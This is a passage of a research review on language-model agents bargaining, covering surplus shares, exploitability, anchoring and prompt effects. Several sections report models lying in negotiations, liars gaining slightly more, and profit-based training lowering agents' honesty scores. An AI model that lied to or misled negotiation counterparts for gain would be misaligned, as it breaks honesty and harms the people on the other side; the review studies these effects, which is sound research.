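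Sellers then moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, but usually got nothing they valued in return. When the two sides preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice 63 to 91 per cent of the time. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior did not get a better price. Their average price differed by less than $1,000 from the average in deals where the buyer gave way.

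The final price followed the first price named, much as it does in price-only bargaining, and depended little on how much either side valued price. The first price matters less here because price made up only 17 per cent of the buyer's total score on average. Most of the buyer's advantage came from the other terms.

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to force the agents to logroll. Before each offer, an agent had to name a term to concede and a term to demand in return, and set out a complete package. The deals came no closer to the frontier. Among informed agents, the failure rate rose from 13 to 20 per cent, which Cosentino and colleagues attribute to the template. The rise may be due to chance, because two runs of the same set-up with uninformed agents had failure rates of 13 and 5 per cent.

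The lists did make the deals somewhat more efficient. When both sides had them, the average distance to the frontier fell from 0.084 to 0.053. So information about the other side helped these agents create value but not claim it. *PieArena*'s scaffolding, which also tracks the other side's preferences, increased the total pie. In AgenticPay, each agent writes a private note before every message, estimating the other side's lowest acceptable price and planning a response. Without the note, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 3.5 points lower in one-to-one bargaining and 5.7 points lower in competitive markets.

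Whether the sellers' behaviour is a failure depends on the standard. Cosentino and colleagues assume that a strategic agent would push the other side down to the least it would accept. A car dealer who used one of these sellers to bargain would agree that it had failed. Someone who wanted the two parties to find a good deal together would mind less, although the seller gave up more than such a deal required.

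### Humans, language models and a calculating program

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models in a game without conversation. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone. Every other colour has a private value for each player, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. The players take turns proposing swaps of one colour for another, with nine proposals in all. The other two players decide at the same time whether to accept each proposal. If both accept, the program picks one of them at random to make the swap.

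The players gain from trading because they value the chips differently, as in logrolling. Suppose one player values a blue chip at 20 cents, another values it at 90 cents, and both value a green chip at 50 cents. If the first player trades ten blue chips for ten of the second player's green chips, the first gives up $2 worth of chips for $5 worth and gains $3. The second gives up $5 worth for $9 worth and gains $4.

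Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people, who each played two games and kept their gains from one as a bonus. They then replayed the games from the same starting chips and values, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built program they call a Bayesian agent. The program lists the values each opponent might have, strikes out those that conflict with what the opponent accepts or refuses, and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself. Each group contained only one kind of player. The table gives each group's total gain as a fraction of the most it could have gained without making any player worse off.

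| Players | 2 colours | 3 colours | 4 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Bayesian agents | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The differences between people and GPT-4o are not statistically significant. A second prompt, which had the models draft several proposals and choose among them, changed little.

GPT-4o and people reached similar totals in different ways. In the three-colour game, people gained an average of $1.21 from each of their accepted proposals, while GPT-4o gained 44 cents. People usually asked for about as many chips as they gave, which looks fair but ignores what the chips are worth to each player. GPT-4o gave about 1.8 chips for each one it received. In the two-colour game, Gemini lost an average of 30 cents on each of its accepted proposals, although its instructions were to propose only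 trades with a positive value. The Bayesian agents gained $3.17 from each of their accepted proposals, but other players often refused their offers.

GPT-4o's generosity did not lower its group's total, because whatever one copy gave away another copy received. We can't tell from that total how GPT-4o would do against a tougher bargainer, and Qian and colleagues did not mix the groups. The Bayesian agents also had an advantage that they would lose in mixed groups. Their program assumes that opponents accept any trade that leaves them better off, which was true here because every opponent ran the same program. People sometimes refuse profitable offers they find unfair, so the program might do worse against them.

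Both language models date from May 2024. Two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did worse than GPT-4o. About nine in ten of their offers traded one chip for one chip, so they did little to find larger gains.

### Who takes the larger part

*PieArena* matched GPT-5 with business students who had taken a negotiation course. When they negotiated the price of a property, GPT-5 got an average of 60.3 per cent of the surplus and the students got 39.7 per cent, over 68 sessions. In a job negotiation with several terms, GPT-5 averaged 46.2 per cent and the students 53.8 per cent over 40 sessions, a difference small enough to be chance.

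GPT-5 had an edge in the single-issue property negotiation but not in the multi-issue job negotiation. The number of issues may not explain this, because the experiments differed in other ways. The students always sold the property and GPT-5 always bought it, so some of its 60 per cent share may come from an advantage that case gives the buyer. In the job negotiation, Zhu and colleagues assigned the roles at random. The students did the property negotiation in class and the job negotiation as a take-home assignment, right after lessons on trading across issues. GPT-5 always had scaffolding in the job negotiation. In the property negotiation it had scaffolding in half the sessions, which did not significantly change its share.

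For the games between different models, Zhu and colleagues estimated a skill score for each model from the pie shares. The expected share of the first model is

1 / (1 + e^−z)

where z is the first model's skill minus the second's, plus an adjustment for who spoke first and another for the case and role. With equal skills and no adjustments, z is 0 and the share is 50 per cent. A skill gap of 0.4 gives 60 per cent. Because the formula uses shares, it measures only claiming. A model that always took 60 per cent of a small pie would rank above one that took half of a large pie, even if the second earned more.

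Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 missed a fifth of the pie in the SnyderMed case, yet the model ranked among the leaders at claiming a share in the multi-issue games against other models. The cases differed, so this doesn't prove that the abilities to create and claim value can diverge, but Liang and Xu found something similar in their supply-contract game. A model's size class accounted for two thirds of the variation in efficiency that their design explained, but only 8 per cent of the explained variation in the buyer's share. Its effect on efficiency was still small, at under 5 per cent of all the variation.

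Zhu and colleagues also had a language model check the transcripts for lies, without knowing which models had written them, and compared its verdicts with those of other models and of people. In games between models without scaffolding, the lie rate was 11 per cent for Grok 4, 16 for Grok 3, 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34 for GPT-5.2 and 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. Lying was often more common when the models negotiated only a price. The rate for o4-mini was 47 per cent in the price negotiation and 6 per cent in the multi-issue ones, and the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 50 and 23 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models negotiating only a price have little to argue with except claims the other side can't check, such as costs, urgency or a rival quote.

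Agents that lied more than their opponents got a slightly larger share. Going from equal lie rates to the widest possible gap, where one side always lies and the other never does, is associated with a gain of about 3 percentage points for the liar. This is a correlation, so lying may not have caused the gain. Agents with better reputations, as scored by a language model reading the transcript, tended to get smaller shares. But GPT-5.2 had one of the two highest reputation scores and one of the higher lie rates, which suggests that its lies did not lower its score much.

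### Which agents a user would choose

The best agent for a user to send to bargain depends on which agents everyone else sends, so a table of results between pairs of models isn't enough to identify it. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues treat the choice of agent as a game in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper. Each agent is a strategy, and the payoffs come from having the agents bargain over how to divide a set of items that each side values differently.

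In a made-up example, a tough agent accepts only a large share, and an accommodating agent concedes to it. The table shows what a user earns from each agent.

| The user sends | Against a tough agent | Against an accommodating agent |
|---|---|---|
| A tough agent | 0 | 70 |
| An accommodating agent | 30 | 50 |

If everyone else sends accommodating agents, a user gains 20 by switching to a tough one. If everyone else sends tough agents, a user gains 30 by switching to an accommodating one. The market settles when 40 per cent of agents are tough, because both kinds then earn 42 on average and nobody gains by switching. That is less than the 50 each user would earn if all the agents were accommodating.

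Smithline and colleagues estimated such a game for nine language-model variants, agents trained by trial and error, and agents that follow simple fixed rules. They looked for mixes of agents that are stable in this sense and computed each agent's regret, which is how much a user would gain by replacing it with the best alternative. They also checked whether the divisions were envy-free, meaning that neither side would rather have the other's items. In the example with goods A and B, the first two rows of the table are both envy-free, so an envy-free division can still fall a quarter short of the possible total.

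OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of total value and fairness, and were the hardest to exploit. A simple fixed strategy called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Results like these depend on which agents are in the pool, so a test without Tough could have missed those weaknesses. The results also depend on the prompt, and the models made fewer obvious mistakes when Smithline and colleagues added strategic advice to it step by step.

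## Which agents are exploited, and how?

An agent's exploitability is the share of the surplus it loses to a counterpart that takes advantage of its habits. In the market of agents that Smithline and colleagues modelled, a fixed strategy called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. A simple program can beat a far more capable agent if the agent's habits happen to favor the program.

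### Losing through habit and losing through position

Suppose the lamp buyer, who would pay up to 60, always opens at 45 and then agrees to the midpoint between 45 and the seller's asking price. If the seller asks 55, they settle at 50 and each gains 10. A seller who knows the buyer does this asks 75, and they settle at 60. The buyer then gains nothing, and its half of the surplus goes to the seller.

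A better disagreement payoff for one side also costs the other side money, even if the other side makes no mistake. For example, the second customer's offer to the lamp seller would cut even a flawless buyer's gain from 10 to 7. To measure exploitation, a researcher has to keep both sides' positions fixed and change only the agent, or search for the counterpart that does best against that agent.

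*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measures how much an opponent can gain from a model's predictable play in matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. It selects the opponent's best move using half of each model's replies and scores that move on the other half. The opponent earned 16 per cent more than its equilibrium payoff against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 56 per cent more against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. When the models could use a randomizer, the gain was 14 per cent or less against each of the six models tested.

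Bargaining studies rarely search for the counterpart that could take the most surplus from an agent. Most pair models with each other, so an agent's worst result is only a lower bound on what a counterpart that knew its habits could take.

### The same goods with two different agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) kept people's positions fixed and changed the model that bargained for them. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office about what they would sell or buy and at what prices. Each participant had $100 to spend and an agent that posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting them.

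Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People exchanged the goods after only one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each gap is about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People also completed about two more deals each when Opus represented them.

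The price gaps are statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.03 for sellers and 0.015 for buyers). Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The estimates also measure only differences in price, so they don't show how much of the surplus Haiku's owners lost.

The owners did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and 1 and 7 meant unfair to one side or the other. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be chance.

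This is weak evidence that such losses would go unnoticed in real life, because Haiku's deals never took place and nobody had to pay the higher price. Participants compared lists of deals without knowing which was real. They could, however, see the results of all four runs side by side, whereas someone who sends a single agent to a real market never learns what another agent would have paid.

### The first price named

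In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models haggle over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each played 120 games as seller and 120 as buyer. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles.

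Gemini 2.5 Pro also won the other two games. In an ultimatum game with several rounds of talk, it kept an average of 83 out of 100 when proposing to GPT-4.1 mini and 73 when proposing to a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also took more from GPT-4.1 mini than from any other responder. In the third game, players swapped items from their starting stocks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro went first, each of the other four models in that comparison ended with slightly fewer items, on average, than it had started with.

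Ríos and colleagues also tested for anchoring. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 games against itself, with a new cost (20 to 40) and a new value (60 to 80) drawn for every game. The rank correlation between the first price and the final price was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that sorting the games by first price and by final price gives the same order.

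These correlations probably overstate how much the first price influences the final price. Before comparing the two, the researchers converted each into a position between that game's cost and value. Suppose a seller always opened at 55 and every game ended at 50. The first price would have no influence, but the converted figures would still mostly rise and fall together, because both depend on the same cost and value. A buyer that accepts the first price also produces a high correlation, as in the games between people and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

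Sellers' opening prices clustered at 50 and other multiples of 5, whatever the item had cost them. With an average cost of 30 and an average value of 70, a seller that opens at 50 can get at most half of the surplus, and any concession takes it below half. When Ríos and colleagues widened the gap between cost and value from 10 to 90, the seller did better at small gaps and the buyer at large ones. The switch came at a gap of about 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that Gemini places a higher value on the item when it is selling. A simpler explanation is that the seller cannot see the buyer's value and opens too low when that value is high.

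### Opening high and then giving ground

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger tournament of 15,000 negotiations. Each of five models bought from and sold to all five, including itself, over 600 items listed on Craigslist and Amazon. For 400 items, there was a price that would benefit both sides. For the other 200, the seller's cost was above the buyer's value, so the sensible result was no deal. Neither side knew the other's limit, and the seller always named the first price.

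The next table covers the 400 items on which both sides could gain. It shows each model's average share of the surplus in completed deals and, in brackets, its share if failed negotiations count as zero.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% (46%) | 77% (74%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% (43%) | 73% (67%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% (33%) | 50% (46%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% (32%) | 58% (55%) |
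| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% (21%) | 58% (55%) |

Despite its greedy bargaining, o3 had the highest deal rate in both roles, at 98 per cent as buyer and 96 per cent as seller. As seller, it opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other four opened at about twice theirs. It then cut its price in each round by 55 per cent of the gap between that price and its cost, more than any other seller.

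If the lamp costs 40, a seller with these averages would ask about 122, then 77, then 57. A seller that opens at 80 and gives up 43 per cent of its remaining margin each round, as Gemini 2.5 Pro does, would ask 80, then 63, then 53. The first seller concedes more but is still asking more in the third round, when both prices first fall below the buyer's limit of 60. After one more concession both would ask about 47, so the first seller's advantage depends on the buyer accepting early.

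Bergemann and colleagues describe this as price discrimination, charging each buyer the most that buyer will pay. A high opening lets the seller find out how hard the buyer will resist. o3 took 88 per cent of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68 per cent from a copy of itself. The tournament doesn't prove that the high opening caused the result, because o3 differs from the other models in many ways and nobody tested o3 with a lower opening. The strategy also didn't come from o3 alone, since the prompt advised every model to open aggressively and make ever smaller concessions.

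### Buyers who give way and sellers who sell at a loss

Gemini 2.5 Flash lost the most as a buyer. It conceded 67 per cent of its remaining room in each round, the highest rate of any buyer, and finished soonest, after 5.7 rounds on average. Despite these concessions, it had the lowest deal rate among the buyers, at 86 per cent. Against o3 it got only 12 per cent of the surplus.

The model did about as well as GPT-4.1 when selling, so it was not weak in general. Its losses as a buyer were largest on cheap items, where the surplus is smaller and a mistake takes a larger share of it. It got 17 per cent of the surplus when the buyer's limit was in the lowest fifth and 30 per cent when it was in the highest, while o3's share stayed between 44 and 50 per cent throughout.

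The clearest cases of exploitation are among the 200 items on which no deal made sense. A seller could get zero by walking away, so any sale below cost was a mistake. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 per cent of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent. o3 never sold at a loss to itself. Averaged over all five sellers, o3 bought below the seller's cost in 5 per cent of these negotiations, and no other buyer did so in more than 0.4 per cent.

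### A buyer trained to exploit

A model that learns by bargaining repeatedly with one opponent comes close to the ideal test of that opponent's exploitability. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters to buy from an untrained copy of itself. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. When a deal was made, the reward was

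(buyer's budget − price) / |buyer's budget − seller's cost|

When both sides could gain, the buyer's score was its share of the surplus. The buyer earned 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget. The program running the game stopped the seller from accepting less than its cost.

The buyer's tactics went through four phases over 60 training steps. It first learned to open far below its budget, and its rewards rose. By about step 12 its offers were so low that sellers often walked away, and the deal rate collapsed. From step 20 it opened a little higher and deals recovered. After step 30 it lowered its opening offers again but kept sellers talking for longer, and still closed about 90 per cent of possible deals.

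For one beauty product with a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50, received a counteroffer of $60 and went straight to $56, which left it with no gain. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25, then made a "best offer" of $30 and got the product at that price.

The next table shows average rewards on 128 products not used in training. In the last three columns, the researchers told the seller to plead desperately, to insult and threaten the buyer, or to refuse nearly everything.

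| Buyer | Ordinary seller | GPT-5.4 as seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 30B | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Untrained Qwen3 30B | 0.01 | −0.27 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 |

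The trained buyer beat Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion. Both are more than twenty times its size. Against an untrained seller, it took 84 per cent of the surplus in the deals it closed, so that seller can be made to give up at least that much. GPT-5.4 took 44 per cent from the same seller.

The trained buyer's reward fell by almost half when GPT-5.4 was the seller, so some of the buyer's success may have been specific to its training partner. But GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer fell by more than half against the same seller, which suggests that the seller was tougher. The trained buyer's reported reward of 0.41 is also doubtful, because Liu, Chen and colleagues give the same figure as the buyer's share in completed deals. With a deal rate of 75 per cent, the reward would be no more than about 0.31, still well above GPT-5.4's 0.18.

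Training can raise or lower an agent's share of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, which raised the smaller model's share as a buyer against GPT-4.1 from 22 to 41 per cent. In the second, the models bargained with GPT-4.1 under reinforcement learning, and the smaller model's share fell to 20 per cent.

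Imitation also made the larger model less likely to close a deal as a seller. Its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97 to 49 per cent, then rose to 99 per cent after reinforcement learning. Imitation raised its share of the surplus in completed deals, but to no more than 68 per cent. If failed deals count as zero, its share fell from 38 per cent before any training to at most 34 per cent after imitation.

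Bergemann and colleagues blame their reward, which gave nothing for profit whether an agent sensibly walked away or accepted a loss. Closing a deal could earn something and walking away could not, so the models learned to close. This can't be the whole explanation, because the successful buyer also earned nothing for walking away. But that buyer lost a full point for exceeding its budget, and its whole reward came from surplus, whereas Bergemann's models could get up to 1.5 of their 2.5 points for valid moves and consistent offers. The buyer also trained against an untrained copy of itself, which probably conceded more easily than GPT-4.1.

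### Profit and honesty

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, asked whether agents become less honest when they train for profit. They first tested five models without this training on ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller named a price at the same time and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each side had its own price limit. The experiments varied which agents knew the other side's limit, and the rest knew only the range it came from.

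A better-informed side should get more. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus when each model bargained with itself.

| Model | Both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% | 58% | 35% |

With every model, the better-informed side got the smaller share. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the informed side gave ground towards an extreme price named by the other side. Its knowledge may even have contributed to this, because an agent that knows both limits can work out the equal split and may start near it, while one that doesn't can start at the far end of the range. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found instead that informed buyers gained from Gemini 1.0 Ultra sellers, but in their game the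 seller always had to name the first price.

GPT-5.2 rated the informed agents' honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest), where 2 meant withholding information without lying. The average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3, so the agents mostly made misleading claims, but these did not win them a larger share. In *PieArena*, however, agents that lied more than their opponents got slightly more.

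The researchers then trained Qwen3 8B with its share of the surplus as the reward. When only the buyer trained, prices fell by 45 per cent of the surplus in the condition it had trained for, where it knew the seller's limit. When only the seller trained, prices rose by 35 or 47 per cent of the surplus, depending on the training algorithm. In the second case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. Training taught these agents to use information that the untrained models had not used.

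Honesty scores also fell with training, by 0.35 points for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller, although the reward had no term for honesty or deception. It is less clear that lying increased the agents' earnings. In the example that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reproduce from a model trained in both roles, the messages are almost as bland as before training, but the prices are different. The drop in honesty may therefore be a side effect of learning to propose extreme prices.

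When one model trained in both roles by bargaining with itself, the deals moved in the seller's favour rather than settling on an equal split. When neither side was informed, prices rose by 15 to 23 per cent of the surplus, and the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 to 0.43. The agents also closed fewer deals, and when only one side was informed, the two sides' total gains fell by up to 14 per cent of the available surplus. These results come from one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models may behave differently.

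### Does capability decide who wins?

More capable models usually get better deals than weaker models from the same family. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, haggle over real products. The larger ones got better prices as buyers and as sellers, whether they faced another Qwen2.5 model or DeepSeek-R1. Opus's advantage over Haiku and GPT-4.1's over GPT-4.1 mini fit the same pattern, although Ríos and colleagues point out that the two GPT models have similar scores on general benchmarks.

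In the main nine-model tournament of Zhu, Sun and colleagues, o3 was the strongest overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest. The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the choice of buyer changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the choice of seller changed it by up to 14.9 points. A merchant may therefore lose more money than a customer by using a weak model.

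Across model families, capability is a poor predictor of which agents are exploited. The strongest evidence is the trained 30-billion-parameter buyer, whose untrained version earned almost nothing. Among the untrained buyers in the same test, Llama 3.3 70B did worse than OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open-weight model with reasoning. Developers' habits can also matter more than capability. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract game, Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max, gave away most of the surplus as a seller.

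In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models against the same simulated counterpart. All but GPT-4o mini closed at least 95 per cent of the possible deals, but those 12 models' shares of the surplus ranged from 52 to 69 per cent, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 got a larger share than GPT-5.5. GPT-4o mini got 19 per cent, less than a program that gave up 1 per cent of its remaining room to concede with each offer.

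The choice of model still matters a lot. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated year of running a business, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81 per cent of the bargaining range with its suppliers and Kimi K2.6 kept 60 per cent. Accepting the first quote would have kept 50 per cent. Average results differed about four times as much between models as between the six types of supplier.

Language models have also lost to programs built only for bargaining, as they did to the Bayesian agents in Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (November 2026), de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues tested nine open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters in a simulated freight market, where shippers and carriers negotiate over many routes at once. The market matches each shipper with at most one carrier, so an agent that holds out for a better price can lose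 the deal to a rival. The language models did significantly worse than the two strongest purpose-built programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none.

The largest models did not take part in the freight experiment, so its results are only weak evidence of how they bargain. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest raw profit of the 12 participants on the shippers' side, although its lead could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 70B won a match in only 2.5 per cent of negotiations because it ran on the researchers' single-processor workstation, where its answers took longer than the 90-second limit. It might have bargained well on faster hardware.

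## How much do framing, persona and instructions change the split?

How an agent bargains depends partly on its prompt, which its deployer can rewrite. Prompts differ in four main ways. They frame the game by describing the setting, the sum at stake and the form the answer must take. They may assign a persona, meaning a character, trait or role for the model to adopt. They set a goal, such as earning as much as possible, and they may add tactical advice, such as what opening offer to make.

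Differences between models give a sense of how large these effects are. Araujo and Uhlig's six models offered between 7.5 and 68 per cent on average in the ultimatum game and would accept between 0.2 and 47 per cent. A prompt that moves a single model across much of either range matters about as much as the choice of model.

### Begging and insults

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) used NegotiationArena, a program they built to run bargaining games between language models over several turns. They set a copy of GPT-4 with no persona against a second copy that had a "desperate" persona, a "cunning" persona or none. The desperate player had to beg and pretend to be in great need. The cunning player had to be sly, and to insult and humiliate the other side. Each pairing played 80 games of dividing $100, 80 of haggling over a price and 80 of swapping goods.

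Faking desperation raised a player's payoff by 20 per cent. The cunning persona raised the win rate but not the average payoff. Without a persona, the player who moved second almost never got more than half of the $100. With the cunning persona, it got the larger share in 82 per cent of the games that had a winner. Its average payoff stayed at about $49 because some talks broke down and left both sides with nothing. The win rate excludes those games. For example, a player who gets $70 in every deal but fails to reach a deal in three games out of ten also averages $49.

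Both prompts combined a character, a tactic and the aim of getting more than the default, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The gain from begging may also be specific to GPT-4. In the 2026 tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, a seller that pleaded desperately barely lowered GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer, while a seller that insulted and threatened cut it by two thirds. Some of the larger drop may come from failed deals, in which the seller also earns nothing.

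### One extra turn

Bianchi and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4 handles slight changes to the rules. In the textbook ultimatum game with 10 units to divide, it accepted almost every positive offer, as a player who cares only about money should. In a second version, player 2 could make a counteroffer, which player 1 then accepted or rejected. Player 1 faced the same final choice as the textbook responder, to take the offer or get nothing, but GPT-4 was less likely to accept smaller offers in this version.

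GPT-4 sometimes named the ultimatum game in its written reasoning, so Bianchi and colleagues think it may have memorised the rule of accepting any positive amount without being able to apply it elsewhere. Another difference between the two versions could explain the result. Player 1 holds the money at the start, so it may treat a low offer as a loss, whereas the textbook responder starts with nothing. Human proposers who have paid for their position also expect to keep more.

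### Instructions about goals

In another test, the buyer valued an object at about ten times what it cost the seller. The buyer should accept the seller's first price or counter with a lower one. In 41 of 100 games GPT-4 countered with a higher price than the seller had asked, compared with 11 of 100 for an ordinary buyer. Its offers usually fell near the average of the last two prices named, and Bianchi and colleagues suspect that it treated meeting in the middle as a requirement. Telling GPT-4 to be "self-interested" made no significant difference, probably because this clarified its goal but didn't correct its strategy.

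An agent that misreads its goal can lose its whole share of the surplus. In about a fifth of its sales, GPT-3.5 read the line stating its production cost, 40, as an instruction to sell for exactly 40, which would leave it no profit. Specific numbers in a prompt seem to have more influence than general aims. The house buyers in Shah and colleagues' experiment opened at the target price in their prompts, and the discount factors in Liang and Xu's prompts moved the buyer's share by up to 19 points.

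### Stakes and the form of the answer

The sum at stake also affects the split. When two copies of GPT-4 played the ultimatum game in NegotiationArena with larger and larger amounts, the first player's share kept rising and reached almost 79 per cent of $10 billion. The buyer's advantage in price haggling also grew when all the figures were multiplied by the same factor, which should have made no difference. The ultimatum result at least resembles human behaviour, since people reject unequal offers less often when the sums are very large.

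Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested wording details that experimenters often treat as harmless. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B five decisions from four economic games, including both roles in the ultimatum game, and collected 100 answers per condition. When the models had to pick from 21 listed amounts instead of naming any number, 11 of the 20 averages changed significantly.

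Some of these changes were unavoidable because the list left out the model's original answer. When GPT-4o could name any amount, it always gave $1 as the least it would accept from a pie of $100, but the listed amounts went up in steps of $5. Moving from $1 to $0 or $5 counts as a changed result but barely affects how the money is divided.

The split changes much more with whose money is at stake, or at least with the accompanying wording. In Araujo and Uhlig's regression, Llama 3.3 70B offered an AI about 72 points less when advising a person than when playing for itself. That drop is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest average offers among the six models.

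### Personas from demographic labels to measured traits

Wang and colleagues also assigned 14 personas by gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. These significantly changed 100 of 280 average results. They changed responders' results in the ultimatum game most often (29 of 56) and contributions to a shared pot least often (7 of 56). Occupations changed results 48 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the other labels.

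These counts measure how often a persona had a significant effect, not how much money it moved. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 give nearly the same answer every time, so even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. None of the personas changed how consistent the models' choices were in a separate set of budgeting tasks, which suggests that a persona affects a model's preferences but not its competence. Wang and colleagues advise experimenters to use personas only when studying their effects. They also cite earlier evidence that male and female labels can both move a model's answers in the same direction, compared with no label, so having a persona at all may matter more than which one it is.

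Detailed personas might do better than one-word labels. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) created 1,000 agents and gave each one the age, gender and 21 measured traits of a different American who had taken part in a paid survey. The traits included altruism, patience and dislike of having less than others. The agents divided 100 coins, worth 10 cents each, and responded to 1,000 offers that people had made in an earlier experiment. Other agents had only six of the traits, or none.

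The table compares the agents with the people in that earlier experiment. Kitadai and colleagues measured the gap as a Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of answers would have to move to match the other. The last two columns show how much the gap shrank with whichever list of traits worked better.

| Model | Usual offer without traits | Usual offer with traits | Gap in offers shrank by | Gap in responses shrank by |
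|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 40 | 50 | 18% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | spread more widely below 50 | 14% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 50 | 33% | 64% |

Without traits, all three models accepted almost any offer above 20 coins. With traits, they refused low offers more often, and acceptance rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does in people. Adding traits changed the offers themselves by only about ten coins. Kitadai and colleagues explain that a responder judges a fixed offer, while a proposer has to predict someone else's reaction, and the proposer's own traits help little with that.

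The experiment probably overstates the effect of the traits. All the agents ran at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. The 1,000 agents without traits therefore amounted to one agent asked 1,000 times, and almost any variation between prompts would have brought their answers closer to those of a varied human population. Giving agents randomly shuffled traits would show how much of the gain depends on the real ones. Some traits, such as a willingness to punish and a dislike of having less, also come close to specifying the answer.

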